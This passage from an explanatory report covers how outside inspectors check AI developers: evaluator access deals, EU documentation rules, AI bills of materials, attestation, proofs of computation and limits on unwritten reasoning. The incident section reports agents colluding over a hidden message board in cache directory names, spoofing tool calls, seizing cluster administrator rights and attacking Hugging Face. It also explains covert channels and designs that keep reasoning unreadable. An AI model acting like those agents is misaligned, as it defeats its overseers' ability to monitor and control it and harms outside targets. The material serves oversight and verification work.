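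Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

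Reuters lists architecture, along with customer data and legally privileged information, among the things that remain off limits to METR. A shorter account, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, mentions "certain model architecture details" only as something Anthropic may redact from what METR publishes. The difference matters because METR could still publish its conclusions about the architecture if Anthropic only redacted the details, but would have no conclusions to publish if it never saw the architecture.

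Both restrictions seem to apply to architecture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes it as an exception to what staff may share with METR and as a category open to redaction. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic withholds architecture by default, for fear of leaks, but will generally share it after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

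This probably matters little for most of METR's work. Evaluators don't need to know the number of layers to find out whether a company ignored a warning from its own monitoring system. But an evaluator who can't see the architecture can't work out how much reasoning the model could do without writing it down, and has to take the company's word for it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei on 12 September by pledging the same employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The assessors' access depends on the task and can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as calling these "some of the same internal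 resources our researchers use". The table sets out the main terms.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, code, data and training results | Only agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to |
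| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; later, probably, a test of its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | No publication of results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
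| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and the two organisations plan a broader assessment for early 2027.

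Apollo's terms are similar. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats the right to explain its own limits publicly as essential to the deal.

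The limits on assessors' contact with staff have drawn particular criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement could easily deter the employees with the most to tell. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

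METR had published its own proposals on 14 October, a month before OpenAI's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. It also proposed that evaluators running experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for an alignment assessment. METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for within the chosen training run, but it needs a new agreement to follow a problem into another run or another part of the company.

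Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention the pledge. He is right that the pilot falls short of the pledge, and Transluce's own description of its access makes this hard to dispute.

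Narrow access is sometimes enough. Transluce, for example, can judge the quality of a set of tests without reading Slack messages. But inspectors with narrow access may miss problems that nobody thought to include in the agreement. Apollo will examine whether a model's reasoning about subverting its developers would be detectable, which depends partly on how much reasoning the architecture lets the model do without writing it down. None of the four published tasks is a review of the architecture itself, although Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a way to report on it.

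### What European law requires

All the access described so far depended on the companies' consent. The European Union's AI Act makes some access compulsory. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

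A provider must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must include the model's architecture, how many parameters (essentially weights) it has, how the training process was designed, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and information about the training data and computing power. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations and, where applicable, explain in detail how the software components feed into one another.

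In principle, this covers both the layout of the network and the system around it, two of the things people call the architecture. It doesn't cover what training has put into the weights, which a written description couldn't capture. How much it reveals also depends on how much detail the AI Office insists on. For example, "a transformer with 500 billion parameters" describes an architecture but leaves out whether anything besides tokens carries over from one step to the next.

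Companies that build products on a model are also entitled to documentation that covers its architecture and number of parameters, although the provider can protect its trade secrets. The public gets neither set of documents.

If the documents don't settle whether a provider is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives the Commission leverage that no embedded evaluator can match.

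Companies can sign the Act's Code of Practice to help demonstrate compliance. Signatories have to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, and that the Code doesn't define any of these. They match the terms to their own levels, with AL1 as best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as more innovative. This is their interpretation, not the Commission's, and they expect the standards to change. If they are right, a company could in some cases satisfy the Code with black-box access and minimal information, which Casper and colleagues consider inadequate for a rigorous audit.

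### Secrets, security and the need to see

Companies have reasons to limit inspectors' access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters will learn how to get around those filters, and that knowledge would be useful to criminals. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. This is a practical concern because METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

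Even modest access can reveal part of the architecture. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others (2024) that recovered details of a model's size from the probabilities it returned. The method relies on the network's last step, which scores the possible next tokens. Suppose the network represents each token as a list of 5,000 numbers and has a vocabulary of 50,000. It computes the 50,000 scores from the 5,000 numbers by multiplying and adding, so only about 5,000 sets of scores can be independent, and every further set is a weighted sum of those. An outsider who collects enough sets can count the independent ones and learn the length of the list, which the company may have wanted to keep secret.

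Engineers and lawyers have several ways to reduce these risks. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like on the model through an API but can't copy the weights. Auditors can also work on site using the company's machines, with temporary accounts and a log of every file they open. Other industries already use on-site review. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that US bank regulators plan to limit how they send and store highly sensitive information about banks, partly by reviewing it on site instead.

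A more technical remedy is the secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that can run an evaluator's program on a company's model without either side seeing the other's material. Enclaves can also support attestation, a signed record from the hardware of which software is running. Zero-knowledge proofs could serve a similar purpose by letting a company prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools still need to be more efficient on very large computations and easier to operate.

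These measures protect weights much better than they protect architecture. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which nobody could memorize, but a new way of connecting the layers may fit in a sentence. This is probably why Anthropic treats architecture more strictly than much else that METR can see. For some questions, an enclave could also help protect architecture. It could run an agreed program on the full computation graph (the diagram of all the operations and what feeds into what) and release only the length of the longest unwritten run of steps. The evaluator would still need assurance that the graph was the real one.

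Redactions address a different risk, that a published report will reveal too much. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted original and publicly assessed the redactions against four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were convincing. Access that a company grants voluntarily can still lead to an unfavorable finding. In a later review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

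Redactions can limit what inspectors report. On 5 November, METR published an analysis based on interviews with Anthropic's staff and on internal data the company provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

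Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a road map and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is a plausible reason for keeping such details from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping them from METR's staff, who work under confidentiality rules. METR can dispute a redaction only if it has read the redacted passage, so its right to object in public doesn't help with any architecture that Anthropic decides not to show it.

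## Establishing what the system consists of and that it is the one in use

Before examining a network's internals, inspectors need to check that the developer's list of parts is complete and that the system they are inspecting is the one people use. Careful study of one model is of little use to customers whose requests go to another, or who use the same model with a tool the inspectors didn't know about.

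### Listing the parts

Manufacturers keep a bill of materials for each product, a structured list of its parts and sub-assemblies, and software developers have adopted the idea. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a nested inventory of the elements that make up an application or system. When someone finds a flaw in a library, a company with good SBOMs can quickly look up which of its products contain that library.

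Two machine-readable SBOM formats are in wide use: SPDX, developed under the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, introduced by the security organisation OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) notes that ordinary SBOMs don't capture the full complexity of AI systems, and both formats now have extensions for AI. The AI profile in SPDX covers a model's architecture and parameters, its training data and methods, its performance and the software it depends on. CycloneDX can also describe machine learning models, as well as the outside services a program calls, their addresses and which way data flows.

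In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines on the minimum that such an inventory should contain for an AI system. They call for the system's components, the data flow between them, a description of each model's architecture, and a hash of each model file (a short fingerprint, explained below). Their examples of data flow include the protocols that agents use to communicate with each other.

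The guidelines have no separate entry for the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, or for stored memory. This is a serious gap, because a written policy in the instructions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes by more than half in OpenAI's office tests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would add system prompts, the memory an agent starts with, and the servers that connect it to tools and can give it new instructions while it works. The proposal does not yet have a ratified standard or a working tool.

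For the coding assistant from the earlier examples, a useful list might look like this.

| Part | What to record | How to catch a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Name, version and hash of the main model and of every helper, such as a model that summarises long files | Log which model files the servers load over a week |
| System prompts | Full text, version, and which users get which | Capture the complete input to the network in a sample of live requests |
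| Tools | Version, permissions, and the outside addresses each tool can reach | Compare with the record of network connections |
| Memory | What the system stores, for how long, who can read it, and whether it is in readable text | Put a marked string into one session and look for it in later ones |
| Channels | Every place where one agent can write and another can read | Match recorded transfers of data against the diagram |

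Software can fill in part of an inventory. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) presents a generator that produces inventories in SPDX 3.0 format and describes practical tools of this kind as scarce. A generator saves a lot of typing, but it records only the components its collectors can detect.

CycloneDX also has a field in which the author declares whether the inventory is complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness. Inspectors should insist that the developer give an answer, because a single unlisted part would disprove a claim of "complete".

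### Mapping the channels

Channels are the hardest entries to get right because many are not components that anyone installed. The usual tool is a data-flow diagram, with a box for each component and an arrow for each path data can take.

If designers draw only the paths they intended, the diagram will miss the unintended ones, which an inspector most needs to know about. Starting from permissions is safer. For every shared resource, the inspector lists which agents can write to it and which can read from it. If agent A can write something that agent B can read, there is a channel from A to B, whatever the resource is for. Such channels include shared folders, error logs and file names.

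Even an agent that can only request files by name can send a message through its requests if other agents can see which names it has requested. If the agent can choose from 1,000 existing files, each request can carry about 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. If the agent can make up names, it can put whole sentences in them.

Checking resources is also much quicker than checking pairs of agents. A group of 1,200 agents contains 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs, but a single store that all of them can read and write connects every pair.

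### Comparing the diagram with real runs

Permissions may not work as documented, so the diagram needs testing against the running system. A reasonable procedure has four steps.

1. Record traffic at points outside the agents' control, such as the network gateway and the storage system. An agent may be able to alter its own transcript.
2. Take a random sample of runs and list every transfer of data into or out of each agent.
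3. Match each transfer to an arrow on the diagram. Anything left over is an error in the diagram or a fault in the system.
4. Plant unique strings in one agent's workspace and search for them in the inputs of all the others. This can expose channels that the recorders don't cover, though not if an agent paraphrases or encrypts the string on the way.

As with tests for rare failures, the sample size limits the conclusion. If 300 random runs contain no unlisted traffic, as many as 1% of all runs could still contain some, because at that rate the chance of finding none in 300 runs is about 5% (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05).

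Someone also has to compare the runs. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the incident described below, worries that no individual transcript will make it obvious that agents are coordinating. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time could raise appropriate alerts and still leave staff unable to work out what is going on.

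The comparison also needs repeating because systems change. Radanliev (2026) points out that static inventories can't capture how software behaves when it runs or how its environment drifts, and proposes using AI agents to reconstruct the environment, watch for changed dependencies and assess vulnerabilities. This would keep the inventory more current, but the agents would themselves be parts of the system with their own channels, so the inventory would have to include them.

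### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran security evaluations on agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. It let them install software through Artifactory, an internally hosted package manager. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

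The board consisted of directory names in Artifactory's cache. Agents could create these with only the permissions they needed to install packages, and METR understands that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating. An inventory that followed the G7 guidelines, which give package managers as an example of infrastructure, would probably have listed Artifactory. But it could easily have listed it only as a source of software, without showing that agents could communicate through it.

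An omission like this undermines evaluations as well as security, because anyone who scores them assuming that every agent works alone will misread the results. METR found that these agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached separately.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team observed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders responsible for handling a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or how much it mattered. The security team rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to wipe the board, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, the agents had a new board. If the internal team had added the channel to a shared diagram in May, the people restarting the evaluations would have had a good reason to close it.

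The outside investigators could reconstruct most of what happened on the board. They worked from 1.2 million cache entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many of the transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity.

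A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if the investigators had traced all 100 messages, about 3% of the activity could have come from agents outside the dataset (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05). And since the messages all came from the main board, tracing them couldn't show how much the agents had communicated elsewhere.

The agents also had unsanctioned communication outside the main board. Another board in a different part of Artifactory was active five hours before the main one, and some agents shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory. METR's understanding was consistent with this figure, but METR did not investigate it carefully. Its scans of the transcripts suggested that channels outside Artifactory carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

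The investigators also could not be certain that their records were intact. About 7% of the transcripts contained spoofed tool calls, in which the agent had run a different command from the one on record. All the successful spoofing they found was small in scale and easy to spot. They saw no sign that agents had deleted messages or edited logs afterwards, but couldn't rule it out. By the time OpenAI copied the cache on 20 July, agents had obtained administrator rights over the cluster that ran Artifactory.

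They also could not experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it even to its own researchers. This meant they could not rerun it with the channel closed to see what difference the board had made. They also could not answer most questions about activity before 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all of its transcripts date from 7 July or later.

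### Identifying a file by its hash

Once the list of parts is right, the inspector needs to know that the model on it is the one answering users. If the inspector can access the model file, a cryptographic hash can confirm this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a number 256 bits long, so there are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. The same file always gives the same value, and changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

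The inspector computes the hash of the weights they examined and records it in their report. Later, anyone with access to the file in use can compute its hash and compare the two. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes an inventory, based on CycloneDX, that stores a SHA-256 hash of the model file for this purpose. A computer that hashes one gigabyte per second needs only about 33 minutes for a two-terabyte model file.

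A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. The clean coding assistant and the backdoored one would have different hashes, but comparing them wouldn't show which one has the backdoor. A harmless change, such as saving the weights in another format, also changes the hash, so the developer needs to record a hash for every version it uses.

The main weakness of identifying a model by the hash of its file is that people who use the model over the internet never see the file. A company could publish the hash of the inspected model and run a different one.

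### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation connects the hash to a running machine. It relies on a processor that contains a secret signing key, for which the manufacturer has issued a certificate.

1. As the machine starts, the processor or other trusted code hashes each piece of software before running it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. A user's device sends the machine a fresh random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old answer.
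3. The processor signs the measurements together with that number.
4. The device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the measurements against a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the device encrypts its request so that only the attested machine can read it.

This is good evidence of which software a machine has loaded. It covers the weights only if that software also measures the model file and prevents any other from running. The developer has to buy suitable hardware, accept some loss of speed and keep an up-to-date list of approved versions.

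Attestation doesn't show that the approved software is free of bugs, and it depends on trusting the manufacturer to have kept the keys safe. Researchers have also extracted secret keys from several kinds of secure processor, in some cases by attaching equipment to the memory. Such physical attacks are a greater concern for an inspector checking an AI company than for a cloud customer who fears outside hackers, because the company owns the machines and can tamper with them unobserved.

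### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024. Its phones and computers handle simple AI requests themselves and send harder ones to servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design of those servers, which Apple built to give users security and privacy guarantees that outsiders can check.

Apple promised to publish the software image of every version it runs in production. It lists each release in a public append-only log, so Apple can't remove or change old entries without outsiders being able to tell. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple says that users' devices will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software.

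The log makes it hard for Apple to treat one user differently. Suppose Apple wanted to run a version of the software that copied a particular person's requests. The person's phone would not send requests to that version unless it was in the log, and if it was in the log, researchers could download it and find the change.

In October 2024, Apple released a security guide, the source code of some key components and a set of tools for researchers. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that the tools let people use a Mac to inspect releases, check that the log is consistent, and start a release in a virtual machine to modify and debug it. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports a top reward of $1 million for demonstrating an attack that runs arbitrary code with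 arbitrary privileges.

So outsiders can check most of the steps themselves, although they still have to trust Apple's hardware. They can verify how the servers treat people's data, but not whether the model gives biased or dangerous answers, which the design was not meant to show.

An AI company could use the same arrangement to prove that users are getting an inspected model. It would put the hash of the weights in the log, the inspectors would name that hash in their report, and users' software would send requests only to servers running that model. Publishing the hash wouldn't reveal the weights, but publishing the software that runs them could reveal the architecture, which companies like Anthropic are reluctant to show even to METR. The company could instead give the code to a few inspectors under confidentiality rules, but then everyone else would have to trust those inspectors.

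### Zero-knowledge proofs of a computation

A zero-knowledge proof could establish which model produced an answer without special hardware and without revealing the weights. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. When a user sends a request, the company runs the model and constructs a proof that the committed weights produce that output from that input. The user's software checks the proof.

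A simpler method, due to the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, illustrates how someone can check billions of multiplications without repeating them. Suppose a company claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C, and that each has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 5,000<sup>3</sup>, or 125 billion, multiplications of individual numbers. Instead, the checker picks a random column of 5,000 numbers, r, and works out A × (B × r) and C × r. This takes three steps of 25 million multiplications each, or 75 million in total, which is about 1,700 times fewer. The two results will agree if C is right, but if C is wrong they will almost certainly differ, because the company couldn't know r in advance.

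In this version, the checker can see all three tables. Zero-knowledge systems combine more elaborate random checks with masking, so the checker learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

Constructing the proof takes most of the computation. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. If every proof took the full 15 minutes, a service with ten million requests a day would need more than 100,000 such systems running around the clock. Newer methods may well be faster, but the largest models are many times bigger.

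A company could prove a random sample of its answers instead of all of them. If it used the wrong model for 1% of requests, 300 randomly chosen proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing it. The user or inspector would have to choose the requests after receiving the answers, because otherwise the company could use the right model only for the requests it knew would be checked.

The proof covers only the computation written into it. If it covers only the main network, the company could still change the user's prompt beforehand or filter the answer afterwards. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they usually prove a rounded version of the model, whose results can differ slightly from those of the model on the ordinary servers. A valid proof also doesn't show that an answer is safe, because the model that produced it could have a backdoor.

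### Comparing outputs

All these methods need the developer's cooperation. Customers who can only query the service can still compare its replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two identical copies will often reply differently to the same prompt. The customer therefore has to collect many replies from each and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

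Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem. Their preferred tests use a score for how similar two replies are, for instance the share of positions at which they have the same character. The tester then calculates

D = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

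If the sets come from the same distribution, D should be close to zero. If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, then D = 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To find out whether 0.12 is more than chance would produce, the tester pools the replies, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, repeating this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 0.12 or more, the tester concludes that the service is running something different.

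Gao and colleagues tried a simple test of this type on several changes to models, including quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money). With an average of only 10 replies per prompt from each source, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the changes. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven had a different output distribution from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would flag only one or two of 31 services running the released weights unchanged.

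Those results describe the market of two years ago. Failing the test doesn't show that a service is acting in bad faith, because it may have quantised the model, added a watermark to the text or made a mistake in its software.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that the problem persists in "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known commercial models. It combined Model Equality Testing with LLMmap, a method that identifies a model by its replies to selected questions. On a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark, the replies that one provider sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from the official ones. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

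Comparing outputs would therefore almost certainly fail to distinguish the two coding assistants, which differ only when the prompt contains the trigger. It can also fail if a provider recognises the test prompts and sends them to the genuine model. Customers can make test prompts harder to recognise by sending them from ordinary accounts, mixed with ordinary work.

An inspector who holds the weights can also rerun real requests. If the provider discloses the random numbers it used to pick each token, the inspector can check the reply token by token, allowing for rounding differences between machines. This makes cheating much harder than a comparison of averages does, but the inspector needs the full input that reached the network, including the system prompt and anything retrieved from memory. If the list of parts omits either of these, the rerun can fail even when the weights are correct.

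## Measuring how much reasoning an architecture can leave unwritten

Once inspectors know a system's components and which network is running, they can calculate how long that network could reason without writing anything people can read. The calculation is based on an argument about how information moves through a transformer.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Attention lets each layer of a transformer use information from earlier tokens, but only what the layer below computed for them. The fifth layer can use the fourth layer's results for every earlier token, but never the sixth layer's. The last layer's results can reach the first layer only through a token that the network outputs, which then becomes part of the input.

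A network with 26 layers can therefore look back at the text at most 26 times in a row, each time depending on the result of the previous look, before it has to write a token. A longer prompt gives the network more to process in parallel but doesn't lengthen this sequence.

Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes written reasoning necessary for hard tasks. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah aimed to make the argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).

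"Hard" here means that a task has many steps that must be done one after another. Adding up 1,000 numbers isn't hard, because 500 people could each add two of them, 250 people could add those sums in pairs, and so on, giving the total after ten rounds. A treasure hunt with 1,000 clues, each of which says where to find the next, takes 1,000 steps however many people help. Complexity theorists think some useful problems are like the treasure hunt. If widely believed but unproven conjectures are true, one such problem is planning a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance.

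The argument doesn't cover tasks short enough for the network to finish before it writes anything. To identify these tasks, researchers need a way to count steps.

### Counting the steps

Counting layers is a crude method, because engineers don't agree on what a layer is. For example, many networks rescale their lists of numbers between other operations, and it isn't obvious whether each rescaling should count as a layer. An attention layer also performs more steps in sequence than a layer that only multiplies and adds.

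Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a measure from complexity theory called circuit depth. A circuit here is a diagram that breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would be the time the calculation took.

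Different circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a function is the depth of its shallowest circuit. This definition needs a limit on circuit size, because a giant table of ready-made answers, like Block's list of conversations, could make a very long calculation look shallow.

To get from depth to opaque serial depth, the analyst marks the points in the computation that people can read, such as the tokens. Each readable point u is a function of the readable points before it. The definition is then

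opaque serial depth = the largest value, over all readable points u, of the circuit depth of the function that computes u.

In other words, it is the longest run of operations between one readable point and the next.

Finding the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as a large network is probably impossible in practice. But the network is itself such a circuit, so its depth is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that bound as follows.

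1. Mark the readable points.
2. Start at one of them and trace every connection backwards until it reaches another readable point.
3. At each operation on the way, take the greatest depth among the operations that feed it and add the operation's own depth. An operation that combines n numbers, such as a sum, adds log<sub>2</sub> n, rounded up, because gates take the numbers two at a time.
4. Do the same for every readable point and keep the largest total.

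Their first example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output.

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). That makes 2.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four inputs by their weights, all at once (1 step), adds up the four products in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). That makes 4.
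- The output multiplies four numbers by their weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps). That makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The weights don't affect it, so anyone can calculate it before training starts.

### The bound for a real model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, has about a billion weights in 26 layers. Attention covers only the last 512 tokens in 22 of these layers and the whole text, T tokens long, in the other four.

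| Part of Gemma 3 1B | Depth of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a token into a list of numbers | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| Layers that look back 512 tokens | 169 | 22 | 3,718 |
| Layers that look back over the whole text | 151 + 2 log<sub>2</sub> T | 4 | 604 + 8 log<sub>2</sub> T |
| Final rescaling | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| Scoring the possible next tokens | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Whole model | | | 4,370 + 8 log<sub>2</sub> T |

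The model accepts at most 32,768 tokens, or 2<sup>15</sup>, so the bound is 4,370 + 8 × 15 = 4,490. T appears only in a logarithm because attention sums contributions from all the tokens it covers. Summing twice as many numbers takes only one more round, so doubling the length of the text adds 8 to the bound.

Between reading the text and choosing the next token, the network can do at most 4,490 elementary operations one after another. Each operation is much less than a thought, since looking back at the text once and processing the result takes a whole layer, or at least 169 operations.

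A chain of thought raises the limit. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, it can do up to about 4.5 million operations in sequence, but the computation has to pass through a readable token at least once every 4,490 operations.

Larger models are deeper, but not in proportion to their size. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many weights as Gemma 3 1B, but the bound on its depth, 11,662, is only 2.6 times as high. Most of that increase comes from having 62 layers instead of 26. Making the layers wider adds many weights but hardly any depth, because the extra multiplications happen in parallel.

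### Architectures that remove the limit

Several other designs can carry results through more steps without writing them out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare these designs by how fast the depth grows with the number of layers (L), the number of tokens (T) and the length of the list of numbers that represents each token (D). They write this rate as O(...), which leaves out constant factors.

A recurrent network carries a state from one token to the next inside its layers. After a thousand tokens, that state can be the result of a thousand successive updates, none of which is written out as text.

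In continuous latent reasoning, the network feeds its final list of numbers straight back into the first layer instead of turning it into a token. The best-known example is COCONUT, which researchers at Meta described in 2024. Developers have a reason to want this because the list can carry far more information than a token. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, or 2<sup>18</sup>, so choosing one token passes on at most 18 bits. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the list has 1,152 entries of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, which is 1,024 times as much. A network is unlikely to use all those bits, but using even a small part of them would be a large gain.

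A memory made of activations can extend the run of unread steps beyond a single conversation. Suppose an assistant saves some activations at the end of each session, then reads and updates them in the next. After 1,000 sessions, the memory may be the result of unread steps from all 1,000, and the architecture sets no limit on how long this can continue. If the assistant keeps its notes in plain text instead, the memory doesn't lengthen the run of unread steps.

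The table applies the formulas to a network with the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B. The figures in the last column leave out the constants, so they are useful only for comparison.

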